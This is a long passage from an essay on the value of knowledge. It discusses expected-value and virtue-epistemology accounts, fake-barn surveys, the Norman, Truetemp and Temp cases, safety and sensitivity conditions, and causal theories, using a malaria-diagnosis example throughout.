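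Even if the hypothesis is true, it may explain only why people *attribute* extra value to knowledge, not why knowledge has any. Goldman and Olsson reply that philosophers have little evidence about epistemic value except their own and other people's intuitions, and shouldn't simply assume that these intuitions track objective facts about value. So it makes sense to ask where the intuitions come from. Dutant objects that this leaves open whether the intuitions are right. An explanation of how we came to value knowledge could show either that we are right to value it or that we are mistaken. John Stuart Mill gave an explanation of this kind for the love of money, in which people first want money for what it buys and end up wanting it for itself. Most of us think that a miser like this has gone wrong. One could say that valuing a thing for its own sake makes it valuable, but then the miser's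 money would also be worth having for its own sake, and few people would want to defend knowledge in that way.

Dutant also rejects the idea that every instance of a useful type has value. If you learn that aspirin can't affect your kind of headache, you won't bother to take any. You'll think that the aspirin had only seemed useful, not that you are passing up something of value.

### A better bet

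Dutant thinks that appearances of this kind mislead us about knowledge. In Piller's lottery, people ought to take the large pile of tickets because it has the higher expected value, although the winning ticket is in the small one. But expected value is not a kind of value, "just as an expected result is not a result". For example, a person could reasonably be indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 for certain and one that has a one in ten chance of paying $10. Yet she knows that they aren't equally valuable, since the second is worth either $10 or nothing.

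In the same way, he argues, we ought to prefer knowledge to mere true belief even though knowledge is no better. His main argument relies on the view that what a person ought rationally to do depends on what she knows, not on everything she believes. On this view, a doctor who uses a contaminated needle labelled sterile has an excellent excuse, but she is not fully rational, because she didn't know that the needle was safe.

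Suppose believing the truth about some question is worth 1 and believing a falsehood is worth 0. If you know that *p*, then the probability of *p* given what you know is 1, so the expected value of believing *p* is also 1. If you only believe that *p*, the probability given what you know is nearly always lower. William, who is confident that his coin will land tails, knows nothing that makes tails more likely than heads, so the expected value of his belief is 0.5. The coin does land tails, so the actual value of his belief is 1, the same as if he had known. Dutant concludes that William's belief is just as good as knowledge, but that he had no good reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

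The account explains why we look down on William's belief much better than it explains why we look down on beliefs in Gettier cases. The owner of the stopped clock knows that clocks are nearly always right and that hers shows three o'clock. If that makes it 99 per cent likely that it is three, the expected value of her belief is 0.99, so by this measure she is almost as well placed as someone who knows the time.

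One of two worries Dutant raises himself is that his argument may be circular, since it explains why we should prefer knowledge by giving knowledge a special role in deciding what is rational. He replies that it would be circular only if knowledge had that role *because* it is preferable, and he thinks the role is either basic or has some other explanation. This reply is consistent, but it means the argument will not persuade anyone who thinks true or well-supported beliefs guide action just as well.

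The other worry is about hindsight. Once we find out that William's coin landed tails, the probability of tails given what *we* know is 1, so his belief has the same expected value to us as if he had known. Yet many people still think he would have been better off knowing. Dutant tentatively suggests that rationality may require us to want our past and future selves to be rational, whether or not that benefits us. If it doesn't, the expected value of a belief can explain our preference for knowledge only before we learn how things turned out.

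A traveller choosing a method for the next twenty forks in the road can expect to get 19 right with one that is right 95 per cent of the time, and only ten with one that is right half the time. She should choose the first. Dutant can agree with Goldman and Olsson about this, even though he thinks each correct answer will be worth the same whichever method it comes from.

Usually she will have to judge the systems by their records. If she starts at even odds between the two kinds of system, five correct answers in a row make it about 96 per cent likely that she has the reliable one. One wrong answer at the start makes it only 9 per cent likely, because an unreliable system is ten times as likely to get a fork wrong. So she has good reason to try a new system on roads she already knows, where she will notice its mistakes and they will do no harm. And if she learns after a lucky trip that the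 system she used is right only half the time, she should replace it before she drives home, even though a reliable one would have made no difference on the way there.

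## Success that comes from the believer's own ability

A driver who reaches Larissa because her unreliable navigation system happens to be right has been lucky, and nobody would congratulate her on finding the way. Virtue epistemologists think a mere true belief can be lucky in the same way, whereas someone who knows something has reached the truth through her own ability. They hold that reaching the truth through ability is worth more than reaching it by luck, even if the belief lasts no longer and leads to no further true beliefs.

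### Believing as something a person does

Zagzebski reached this view through the example of the espresso machine. Even if the machine deserves credit for the coffee, the coffee tastes no better. So if people produced beliefs as machines produce coffee, giving people credit wouldn't improve their beliefs either. She concludes that knowing something is more like performing an action than making a product. A good motive can make an action better. Saving a drowning child for the child's sake, for example, is better than doing it to avoid having to give testimony to the police (the example is from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Zagzebski thinks a good motive can make a belief better too.

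For Zagzebski, the motive is love of truth, which she thinks underlies intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness, thoroughness and caution. Loving truth is good partly because having true beliefs is good, and partly for moral reasons. It matters morally that a nurse about to give an injection is right about the dose, so it would be wrong of her not to care whether she is. Zagzebski thinks that believing is generally voluntary, but her argument requires only that beliefs have motives and that these motives can make beliefs better or worse.

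One objection in the encyclopedia is that people can gain knowledge from terrible motives. A torturer who waterboards people because he wants to drive them insane may learn exactly how long it takes. Zagzebski could reply that he does want to get the answer right, and that his vile purpose is a separate, underlying motive. But then love of truth is rather ordinary, since anyone who wants to do something effectively wants true beliefs about how to do it. If love of truth means something nobler, much knowledge doesn't require it. Someone who glances out of the window and sees rain knows that it is raining, however she feels about truth.

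Ernest Sosa and John Greco avoid this difficulty by starting with ability instead of motive, so that good eyesight can be enough for knowledge. Brogaard, in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility* (2023), reports Zagzebski's complaint that this misuses the word "virtue". For the Greeks, a virtue was an excellence that eyesight could have, not eyesight itself. That objection is mostly about a word, but Brogaard also makes a more substantial one of her own. She argues that Sosa still needs love of truth, at least for the higher grades of knowledge that he recognises.

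### The archer

Sosa compares a believer to an archer. She might shoot badly and hit the target because she sneezed as she let go. She might shoot well and miss. She might also shoot well and hit the target, but not because of her skill, if a trickster moves the target while the arrow is in the air and a gust blows the arrow to the new spot. We give her credit for a hit only when it comes from her skill.

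The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the principles behind the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Anything a person does with an aim can be successful, can be skilful, and can be successful because it is skilful.
2. A success is an achievement if and only if it is because of the person's skill.
3. Achievements are valuable for their own sake in a way that lucky successes are not.
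4. Knowledge is an achievement, because to know something is to believe it truly because of one's intellectual ability.
5. So knowledge is valuable for its own sake in a way that lucky true belief is not.

The first two premises mostly define "achievement". If the other two are true, the swamping argument no longer applies, because an achievement's value doesn't come from making success likely. As Piller explains, Greco treats knowledge as one case of a kind of success people already recognise in practical life. The argument would also show why knowledge is better in kind, since a lucky true belief wouldn't have this sort of value.

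Sosa supports the third premise by asking what sort of life we would prefer. Most of us would rather reach the truth by our own thinking than have just as many true beliefs put into our heads by brainwashing or hypnosis. This is surely correct, but people would probably object to brainwashing even if they had no interest in intellectual achievement. William, who was confident that his coin would land tails, is a fairer comparison because nobody manipulated him. He still seems to have less to be pleased about than someone who worked out the answer to a question.

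### Achievements that aren't worth much

Some achievements are trivial. Zagzebski imagines someone who finds out how often "the" occurs in a McDonald's commercial. However carefully he counts, he doesn't seem to have gained anything. Other achievements are wicked. A thief who opens a safe by skill has achieved something, but we don't think this is better than if he had found the door open.

Defenders of the argument can reply that every achievement has some value just as an achievement, although its triviality or wickedness may outweigh that value. Or they can reply that achievements are valuable by nature, as pleasure is, even though some particular achievements aren't valuable at all. Either reply is enough if the aim is to show that knowledge is generally worth more than true belief.

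Neither reply shows how much more, though. *You Can't Buy Much with Intellectual Credit* argues that credit is too slight a value to explain how much we care about knowledge, and criticises philosophers for relying on comparisons with sport. The criticism of these comparisons seems right. Archery is almost entirely about skill, because hitting the target has no further use, whereas someone who asks when the last train leaves mostly wants to catch it. Zagzebski notes that some goods, such as health, are just as good when we haven't worked for them, and that love and friendship may even be better that way. She therefore distinguishes what is *desirable* (good for us to have) from what is *admirable* (to our credit). True belief can be desirable, and credit makes it admirable as well. On her view, knowledge is a great good only when the person gets credit for reaching a truth worth having, not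 just for reaching a truth.

Baehr (2011), in *Credit Theories and the Value of Knowledge*, sees a deeper problem for theories that explain knowledge by credit. Their defenders usually claim as an advantage that they can show why knowledge is essentially more valuable than true belief, but Baehr argues that these theories give us grounds to deny that it is. His argument depends largely on whether true belief is always epistemically valuable, because people get credit for accomplishing something worthwhile. Riggs (2009) lists among Greco's own conditions that a person deserves intellectual credit for believing a truth only if believing it has intellectual value. If a true belief about the word count of a commercial has no value, then the person who counted the words deserves no credit for it, and his knowledge is no better than a lucky guess.

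A credit theorist can accept this and say that knowledge is usually worth more. Baehr has also questioned whether any stronger claim needs explaining. His earlier paper *Is There a Value Problem?* (2009) traces the whole problem to a "guiding intuition" that knowledge is more valuable than true belief. According to Dewhurst's *The value problem and the nature of knowledge* (2016), Baehr argues that this intuition doesn't imply that knowledge is *always* more valuable, and that it isn't purely abstract. People who prefer knowledge are presumably thinking of something in particular, such as having good reasons, rather than whatever philosophers might discover knowledge to be.

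### The only unprotected target

The fourth premise has attracted the most criticism. Pritchard imagines an archer who chooses a target, shoots well and hits it, with no wind affecting the arrow. Unknown to her, an invisible forcefield protects every other target on the range and would have repelled her arrow. She was lucky to choose that target, but her hit still seems to be an achievement. Pritchard calls this kind of luck *environmental*. Luck is *intervening* when it comes between the skill and the success, as when the wind blows an arrow off course and back again.

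Alvin Goldman's work in 1976 made the corresponding case about knowledge well known. A man driving through the country sees a barn in good light and believes that it is a barn. He is right, but he doesn't realize that the locals have put up barn façades all over the district. His eyesight is good, and nothing interferes with it. If the archer's hit is an achievement, the driver's true belief should be one too. But many philosophers have held that he doesn't *know* that he is looking at a barn, since he could so easily have stopped in front of a fake. If they are right, something can be an intellectual achievement without being knowledge, and achievement can't be what makes knowledge special.

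Most people who aren't philosophers seem to disagree with them. In *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments* (2014), Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues gave a story to 234 people in streets and parks in New Jersey and New York, and analysed the answers of the 169 who understood it. In the story, Gerald drives with his son through an area where a tornado has destroyed most of the houses and the townspeople have replaced them with façades. He points out a cow and one of the surviving houses. Participants rated whether he knew what he had seen, from 0 ("doesn't know") to 6 ("knows").

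When Gerald had not yet passed any façades, the average rating was 5.05 for the cow and 4.11 for the house. When he had already passed many, the averages were 5.19 and 4.51. People were a little less willing to say that he knew about the house, but on the whole they said that he did. Surprisingly, participants aged 30 or under rated the house almost as high as the cow (4.89 and 4.93), while those over 30 gave it only 3.64, which was not significantly above the midpoint of the scale.

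Turri (2014), in *Knowledge Judgments in "Gettier" Cases*, describes an experiment about a woman whose son asks her whether something is a barn. When it was the only real barn among fakes, 83 per cent of participants chose the answer that she knows it is a barn and should tell him so. When the other barns were real but cheap, 94 per cent did. In another experiment, Emma buys a diamond and puts it in her pocket, and a thief tries and fails to steal it. Over 80 per cent said she knows there is a diamond in her pocket as she leaves the shop. In another version, the stone she bought is a fake and the thief does steal it, but long ago her grandmother secretly sewed a real diamond into the same pocket. Under 20 per cent said she knows. Both versions involve a good deal of luck, so people seem to care what kind of luck it is.

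Philosophers' own verdicts are harder to summarise. The Stanford encyclopedia cites a 2016 study by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann in which most professional philosophers attributed knowledge in a case like that of the barns. But Leiter Reports' *Is the philosopher's concept of knowledge an outlier?* (2020), a blog post, quotes a study that found that philosophers' concept of knowledge differs substantially from everyone else's, including other academics'. The others attributed knowledge in some Gettier cases where philosophers did not. The two findings may be about different kinds of case. Surveys can't settle what knowledge is, but they show that the verdict behind the objection to the achievement account is not obvious, although it was supposed to be.

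Saying that the driver knows also raises a problem. Jennifer Lackey points out that someone who can't tell a Siberian husky from an Alaskan malamute plausibly doesn't know that the dog next door is a husky, even if it is. The driver can't tell real barns from the fakes around him, so it seems that he doesn't know either.

Greco instead denies that the driver has the relevant ability. According to *Achieving Knowledge*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Greco's book of the same name, someone has an intellectual ability relative to an environment if she has a fairly stable disposition to form mostly true beliefs there. Among the façades, the driver's beliefs about barns would mostly be false. But by the same reasoning, the archer has no ability to hit targets on a range full of forcefields, which seems wrong. It is also unclear how large an area counts as the environment. The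 driver is very good at recognising barns in the country as a whole, is very bad at it in this district, and cannot be mistaken in this field. This is much like the generality problem for reliable processes.

Sosa lets the driver have knowledge of a basic kind. In the latest version of his theory, which Brogaard summarises, there are four grades:

- *animal knowledge*, a belief that is true because of the person's ability;
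- *reflective knowledge*, in which she is also right, through ability, that her belief is of that kind;
- *knowing full well*, in which her good judgement about her chances of being right guides her in forming the belief;
- *secure knowledge*, in which she also couldn't easily have been wrong about her own competence.

Someone looking at a car at dusk may know full well that it is a car, but she should suspend judgement about whether it is black, since dark blue cars also look black in that light. The driver among the façades lacks only the highest grade of knowledge.

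Brogaard thinks the higher grades are better because the person deserves more credit for them. This is plausible for the middle two, since it takes skill to judge when to trust one's eyes, but less plausible for the last. Suppose the locals take down the façades overnight, and the driver looks at the same barn again in the morning. His knowledge may now be secure, but he has done nothing to deserve more credit than he deserved the day before.

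### Directions from a stranger

Lackey's main objection is that some knowledge involves hardly any achievement. In *Knowledge and credit* (2009), she defends her example of Morris, who has just arrived at the railway station in Chicago and wants to find the Sears Tower. He asks the first adult who walks past, a lifelong resident, who correctly tells him that the tower is two blocks east. Morris believes her, and now he surely knows where it is. But all he did was ask, and he is right because she knows Chicago.

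Riggs doubts that Morris knows, because taking the word of a random stranger is poor practice. Lackey answers that if beliefs like his aren't knowledge, people know much less than they think. A pupil in her first history class can't tell whether the teacher has the dates slightly wrong, and a passenger can't tell whether the woman in the next seat is really called Amanda. Most of us would say that both can still learn these things by being told. Riggs also explains that a success can be attributable to someone as a thinker without deserving praise, though he admits that attributability still needs an analysis.

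Greco accepts that Morris knows and gives him credit for being able to tell good testimony from bad. Morris does have a little of this ability, since he wouldn't have asked a toddler or believed someone who told him the tower was in France. But he couldn't have distinguished this woman from a sober, respectable-looking liar, so his ability doesn't explain why he ended up with the right address.

Greco and Sosa both add that people can share credit. Sosa compares this to a quarterback who throws a touchdown pass. The quarterback deserves only part of the credit, because the whole team made the touchdown possible. Similarly, Morris could deserve part of the credit for a success that belongs mostly to other people.

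Lackey has a good reply to this. Isabella spends three days on a long mathematical proof. After the first day, her roommate Catherine removes a negation sign from a step as a joke, and after the second day Catherine adds one to a different step. The two changes happen to cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion. She did nearly all the work, so she deserves at least as much credit as Morris, but she doesn't know that her conclusion is true. If partial credit is enough for knowledge, Isabella should count as knowing her conclusion, but if it isn't enough, Morris shouldn't count as having knowledge either.

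Sosa has since explained that what matters is whether belief and truth agree merely by coincidence. This distinguishes Isabella's case from Morris's. Her conclusion is true because two pranks happened to cancel out, whereas it is no coincidence that a lifelong resident gave him correct directions. But on this account, Morris knows the way because his belief is not true by coincidence, and his own contribution hardly matters. A driver with a reliable navigation system is in much the same position, since most of the credit for her correct turns belongs to the engineers. If she and Morris know the way, and their knowledge is worth more than a lucky guess, personal achievement can explain only a little of the difference in value.

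### Does excluding Gettier cases add value?

Kvanvig accepts that virtue epistemologists can explain why knowledge is worth more than a lucky guess, but he doubts that they can solve the secondary problem of why it is worth more than whatever falls just short of it. He assumes that they, like reliabilists, need a separate condition to exclude Gettier cases. He thinks this condition would be so contrived that it is hard to see why anyone should care whether a belief meets it. If so, a virtuously formed true belief is worth as much as knowledge, even in a Gettier case.

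A contrived definition may still pick out something valuable. A full legal definition of a fair trial would be long and full of exceptions, and fair trials still matter. But Sosa, Greco and Zagzebski can answer more directly that they don't need a separate condition. They distinguish a belief that is true *and* formed through ability from one that is true *because* the person formed it through ability. The owner of the stopped clock used a sensible method, but her belief is true because the clock happened to stop at that time. She is like the archer whose arrow the wind blew back on course. If success through ability is valuable for its own sake, her belief lacks a value that knowledge has.

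This is probably the best feature of the achievement account, since it explains in the same way what is wrong with a lucky guess and with the stopped clock. But it depends on "because" having a fairly ordinary meaning. On that meaning, Isabella's conclusion is true largely because of her ability, while Morris's belief is not. To get the right answers about both of them, philosophers would have to adjust the meaning of "because" until it applies to all and only cases of knowledge. Kvanvig could then say that the contrived condition is still part of the account, as part of what "because" means.

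### Skill with a proxy

The country doctor discovered for herself that muddy boots correlate with malaria. She has tested the pattern against years of records, and she carefully examines each patient's boots. When she gets a diagnosis right, it is because of her skill. On Greco's account, her ability depends on how she does in her own environment, where the marsh road is unpaved and her diagnoses are nearly always correct. So her success is an achievement, just as her colleague's is. It may even be a greater one if the colleague is only following the standard procedure for examining blood under a microscope.

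The believer is like an archer who can't see the target through fog but knows that the groundsman always plants a tall flag directly behind it. The archer aims by the flag and hits the centre. She would have missed if the groundsman had put the flag somewhere else, but few people would deny that it was a fine shot.

Nearly every diagnosis relies on a sign of some kind. The doctor recognises mud and owes the rest of her success to the marsh, much as her colleague recognises a certain shape on a slide and owes the rest to the stain that makes the parasite visible. The objection that she is good at recognising mud, not malaria, could therefore be made about her colleague's skill with shapes too. If seeing the shape counts as detecting malaria and seeing the mud doesn't, that must be because the two signs are related to the disease in different ways, and neither doctor's skill explains why one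 relation should be better.

The doctor can also reach some of Sosa's higher grades. If she follows the council's plans for the road and would stop relying on boots as soon as work began, she is exercising good judgement about when to trust her method. Neither love of truth nor Sylvan's respect for accuracy separates her from her colleague. Sosa's highest grade might separate them if the council nearly paved the road last month without telling anyone. But that would be because she could easily have gone wrong, not because she showed less skill.

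## Always right, but connected to the facts in the wrong way

Philosophers have invented several characters who are always right about something but don't seem to have knowledge of it. These cases help to show which relations between a sign and a fact matter. Norman's and Truetemp's beliefs depend on the facts, but neither man has any idea why he is right. Temp has no reason to doubt his source, but the facts change to match it, which is the wrong way round.

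### Norman and Truetemp

BonJour invented the clairvoyant Norman to show that a reliable process can produce an unjustified belief. He first presented three other clairvoyants, whom Hauptli (2013) describes in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. Samantha, Casper and Maud each correctly believe, through clairvoyance, that the President is in New York. Samantha has evidence that he is somewhere else. Casper has often tested his power but never confirmed it. Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that nobody has such a power. A reliabilist can explain why these beliefs are unjustified, because all three people ignore evidence. On Goldman's version of reliabilism, a belief from a reliable process isn't justified if the person had another reliable process available that would have led her not to hold it.

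Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance, or for or against his having it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York City, which is true. In the version of the story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), nothing like a perception accompanies the belief.

BonJour thinks it is irrational of Norman to hold this belief. To show why, he compares it with Norman's belief, based on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. If Norman had to bet on one of the two, BonJour thinks the rational choice would be the belief about the Attorney General, even though Norman's clairvoyance never fails. Someone who knew about Norman's power could rely on him as people rely on a thermometer, and confidently bet on his belief about the President. Norman can't do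 this because he doesn't know that his clairvoyance is reliable.

Robert Fogelin objected that BonJour asks too much. People can tell without looking that their legs are slightly apart. Most have never heard of the sense that tells them this, and many believe there are only five senses, which implies that it doesn't exist. Yet nobody calls them irrational for trusting it. This is a good reply if BonJour means that people must reflect on a source before they trust it. But the example differs from Norman's case, because most people have looked down thousands of times and found their legs where they thought they were, while Norman has never checked whether his clairvoyance is accurate.

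Keith Lehrer's example of Mr Truetemp includes an explanation of how the belief arises. Sankey (2022) quotes the case in full in *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue*. A surgeon implants a "tempucomp" in Truetemp's head, a device that combines an accurate thermometer with a computer. It measures the temperature and makes him think of it. Truetemp has no idea that the device is there. He is only slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, and he never checks a thermometer. He thinks that it is 104 degrees, and he is right, but Lehrer says that he surely doesn't know that it is.

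Someone who hesitates to say that Norman knows may just doubt that clairvoyance could be reliable. That can't be why someone hesitates over Truetemp, since an engineer could explain every step from the warm air to his belief. Like Norman, though, Truetemp has no reason that he can see to trust what he believes.

Sankey suggests that Truetemp lacks intellectual virtue. Truetemp hasn't practised telling the temperature as an archer practises shooting, and he isn't curious about his odd beliefs or careful to check them. Sankey adds that this isn't Truetemp's fault, because the operation also left him unreflective. The point about practice seems weak, since nobody has to practise seeing that a tomato is red. The lack of curiosity seems more important. If Truetemp bought a thermometer and compared it with his thoughts for a month, he would presumably know the temperature from then on, even though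 the device would work exactly as before. So what he lacks at the start is something other than a better connection between his beliefs and the temperature.

Some externalists accept that Norman and Truetemp know. Goldman later tried to explain the disagreement about these cases by distinguishing two kinds of justification. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief is strongly justified if the process that produced it is reliable, and weakly justified if the believer's community regards that process as reliable. Norman's and Truetemp's beliefs are strongly but not weakly justified.

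### Temp

Temp's situation is nearly the reverse. In Pritchard's *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (2012), Temp checks the temperature of his room on a wall thermometer. The thermometer is broken, though he has no reason to think so, and its reading fluctuates randomly within a certain range. Someone hidden in the room controls the thermostat and, whenever Temp checks the thermometer, makes the room's temperature match the reading. Temp's beliefs about the temperature are therefore always true.

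With an ordinary thermometer, the temperature of the room determines the reading, and the reading determines what people believe. In Temp's room, the reading determines both what he believes and, through the helper, how warm the room is. His thermometer works like the dial of a thermostat, which matches the temperature of the room without measuring it.

Pritchard says that Temp's beliefs have the wrong "direction of fit" with the facts, and that it makes no difference whether he has good reasons for them. Suppose the thermometer had worked perfectly for years before it broke. Temp would then be as entitled to trust it as the owner of the stopped clock was to trust her clock, so BonJour's complaint about Norman wouldn't apply to Temp. But unlike the clock's owner, Temp isn't right by luck, because he would have been right whenever he looked.

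### Sensitivity and safety

To define luck more precisely, philosophers ask what would have happened to a belief if things had been slightly different. They call these slightly different circumstances nearby possible situations. This approach has led to two conditions on knowledge.

A belief is *sensitive* if the person would not have held it, by the same method, had it been false. To test this, we imagine situations where the belief is false but everything else is as close as possible to the actual situation, and ask whether she would still hold it. Robert Nozick proposed this condition in 1981 as one of two parts of what he called tracking the truth. The other part requires that she would still have held the belief if circumstances had been slightly different and it had still been true. Someone who takes Johnson's green shirt as a sign that it is Friday fails this second condition, because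 Johnson might wear a red one next Friday.

A belief is *safe* if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way. This means that the person is right in all, or nearly all, of the nearby situations in which she forms a belief by the same method. Sosa, Williamson and Pritchard have defended versions of this condition.

Sensitivity and safety differ because testing for sensitivity can mean considering situations very different from the actual one. Pritchard borrows an example from Sosa. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats, and a few minutes later he correctly believes it is in the basement. If it had got stuck on the third floor, he would still have believed it was in the basement, so his belief isn't sensitive. But if the chute is in good order, the bag could not easily have got stuck, so his belief is safe. Most people would say he knows where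 the bag is, which counts in favour of safety. If the bag only just missed a snag, his belief was unsafe, and Pritchard thinks he didn't know.

An improbable situation can still be a nearby one. Lottie has a ticket in a huge lottery and believes, because of the odds, that it has lost. She is right, but most people would say that she doesn't know this until she reads the result in a newspaper, even if a misprint was more likely than a win. Pritchard explains this by saying that very little would have had to change for Lottie to win, only the way a few numbered balls fell.

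Safety also has to cover more than the particular thing the person believes. Suppose a broken calculator gives random answers and happens to show that 12 × 13 is 156. The user's belief could not have been false, because arithmetic could not have been different. She still doesn't know the answer, and Pritchard says her belief is unsafe because the same method could easily have led her to a different, false answer.

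Norman's belief passes both tests if his power is as dependable as BonJour supposes. Norman wouldn't have believed that the President was in New York if the President had stayed in Washington. Truetemp's belief also passes, since his device would have registered 103 degrees if it had been 103. So these tests can't explain why people hesitate to say that either man knows.

Temp's beliefs are also safe. The thermometer could easily have shown 18 or 23 when he looked, but then the room would have been at that temperature. Pritchard thinks no condition of this kind could exclude Temp. Such a condition requires only that belief and fact match in a suitable range of situations, and a match doesn't show which depends on the other. If your watch agrees with the station clock, you can't tell from that alone which one was set by the other.

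Whether Temp's beliefs are sensitive is less clear, because the answer depends on how we imagine the temperature changing. Pritchard says in a note that they are sensitive, because the helper would have made sure that Temp was right whatever happened. Suppose the thermometer shows 20 degrees and the room is at 20. If the room had been at 18 because the thermometer had wandered to 18, Temp would have believed that it was 18. But if the room had been at 18 because the boiler had failed, the thermometer would still have shown 20 and Temp would have been wrong. When philosophers consider what would have happened, they usually keep the past as it was as long as they can, which favours the version in which the boiler fails. Pritchard could reply that the story guarantees the helper's success, so a failed boiler is a more remote possibility than a different reading.

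### What explains the match

In 2005 Pritchard defended an account of knowledge based on safety alone, as Carter recounts in *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*. Cases like Temp's persuaded him to add a second condition. He now holds that a person knows that *p* if and only if her true belief that *p* is safe and results from her relevant cognitive abilities, so that she deserves a significant degree of credit for being safely right. Pritchard says Temp fails the second condition because the helper is responsible for the match between Temp's beliefs and the facts.

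Pritchard chose the words "to a significant degree" so that someone like Lackey's Morris, who asks a stranger for directions, can know the way. But Temp reads his thermometer carefully, and he would ignore it if it showed 60 degrees or lay in pieces on the floor. He seems to contribute about as much to his true belief as Morris does to his. In *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology* (2014), Broncano-Berrocal argues that the condition Pritchard added to guarantee the right direction of fit fails to do so.

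A more direct solution is to require that the fact explain the belief. Bogardus and Perrin (2020) argue in *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True* that a person knows something if its truth is crucial to explaining why she believes it, meaning that the explanation would fail without it. On this view, Temp doesn't know that the room is at 20 degrees. He believes it because the thermometer shows 20, and the thermometer would have shown 20 whatever the temperature.

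Bogardus and Perrin think this condition should replace safety and sensitivity. Their main example is Smith, who looks at the world's most accurate clock at 8:22, when it is working normally. A radioactive isotope next to the clock will decay at any moment and freeze it at 8:22. If Smith had looked slightly later, she might well have believed it was 8:22 when it wasn't. Her belief is neither safe nor sensitive, but they find it obvious that she knows the time. Anyone who thinks the driver among the barn façades doesn't know what he is looking at may find it less obvious.

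Bogardus and Perrin consider a man with a brain lesion whose only effect on his beliefs is to make him believe that he has a brain lesion. They accept that he knows this, since he believes it because it is true. Surprisingly, the same reasoning implies that Truetemp knows it is 104 degrees, and presumably that Norman knows where the President is.

The view also has trouble accounting for knowledge of the future, because tomorrow's sunrise can't explain what anyone believes today. Bogardus and Perrin answer that the sun's rising every day explains why people have seen it rise, and so why they believe that it always does. Someone who deduces that it will rise tomorrow is in a position to "see" that this is true, and believes it for that reason. This answer relies heavily on the metaphor of seeing, and *Consequences of Explanationism* (2025) offers two counterexamples in which people know things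 by deduction.

### Every knower relies on signs

Temp relies on a sign of the temperature, as does everyone who reads the height of a column of mercury or notices feeling warm. In 1973, David Armstrong used the thermometer as his model of knowledge. He proposed that a belief not based on inference is knowledge if the laws of nature guarantee that someone with a belief of that kind is right, as they guarantee that a good thermometer shows the correct temperature. If relying on signs were a fault, hardly anyone would know anything about the world, so the difference between a good thermometer and Temp's must be in how the reading depends on the temperature.

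The two doctors differ in a similar way. Their diagnoses depend on the following causes, where each arrow leads from a cause to its effect:

```
Colleague:   parasite → shape on the slide → diagnosis

Doctor:      marsh → parasite
             marsh → mud on the boots → diagnosis
```

The parasite causes the shape on the slide but not the mud. Living by the marsh causes both the mud and the infection, so they occur together even though neither affects the other. Suppose for simplicity that all the feverish patients from the marsh villages have malaria and none of the others do. Then both doctors are always right. They would disagree only about a patient whose infection didn't match where the patient lived.

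| Feverish patient | Malaria? | Colleague's diagnosis | Doctor's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager, infected at the marsh | Yes | Malaria | Malaria |
| Townsman with influenza | No | Not malaria | Not malaria |
| Villager with influenza, protected from malaria by a drug | No | Not malaria | Malaria |
| Townsman, infected by a blood transfusion | Yes | Malaria | Not malaria |

The drug removes the parasite but leaves the marsh and the mud as they were. If 30 of the next hundred feverish villagers have taken it and have influenza instead, the doctor will be wrong about all 30 and her colleague about none. Either method can fail in other ways. The doctor will miss cases of malaria if the council paves the road, and her colleague will miss them if the stain has degraded. But as long as everything else works normally, a change in whether the patient has malaria will affect the slide but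 not the boots.

Temp is in the same position as the doctor, with the thermometer reading in place of the marsh. The reading causes both his belief and the room's temperature. If someone opens a window and the helper doesn't notice, the room will cool but Temp's belief will stay the same.

But a common cause doesn't always prevent knowledge. Goldman's *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (1967) requires a causal connection between a fact and a person's belief in it, but the fact need not cause the belief. Suppose a friend tells you on Sunday that he intends to go downtown on Monday, and he does. His trip on Monday can't have caused your belief on Sunday. His intention caused both, and Goldman thinks you could know on Sunday where he would be. If he changes his mind and then a kidnapper forces him to go downtown at gunpoint, your belief was true but wasn't knowledge, because his intention didn't cause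 him to go.

Goldman adds that someone who knows something by inference must have correctly worked out the important links between the fact and her evidence. In one of his examples, a misprint causes a newspaper to report the opposite of what its reporter wrote, and a careless reader overlooks the word "not". The reader ends up with a true belief that the fact helped to cause, but he is mistaken about how the fact reached him.

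This suggests that the doctor can use muddy boots to diagnose malaria in two ways. If she thinks mud shows that a patient has been near the marsh, where the mosquitoes are, she has worked out the causal links correctly, and Goldman could say that she knows. She would also have a reason to ask villagers whether they had taken the drug. If she has only noticed that mud and malaria go together, or thinks wet feet cause the fever, she hasn't worked out the links. Temp hasn't either, since he thinks the room's temperature determines the reading.

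### Three grades of agreement

When a sign is only a proxy for a fact, how much that matters depends on how widely the two agree. They may agree in every case anyone has observed, in every case that could easily arise, or in every possible case.

A good record shows that a method was right in every observed case. Suppose the doctor has diagnosed 300 patients from their boots without a mistake. A method that was wrong one time in a hundred would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing such a record (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The record also covers only the kinds of patient she has seen. If nobody in the district has taken the drug, a thousand more correct diagnoses there would not show whether the method works for patients who have.

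Suppose next that the boots lead to the right diagnosis in every case that could easily arise. Nobody sells the drug within a hundred miles, the nearest hospital does no transfusions, and the council has no money for roads. The doctor's diagnoses are now safe. She could still go wrong, but only if several things changed. That risk may be too small to worry about this year, but it may still matter to someone deciding how to train doctors for the next fifty years.

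At both of these grades, someone who cares only about truth can explain why the boots are worse than the slide: using them gives the wrong diagnosis in some cases where the slide would give the right one. She needn't value the connection between parasite and slide for anything except the correct diagnoses it leads to. But if the laboratory mixes up two slides in every hundred, and going by the boots gives a wrong diagnosis only once in a hundred, she should go by the boots. Her explanation also shows only why one *method* is worse than another, not why a particular correct diagnosis would be worth less for having come from the boots.

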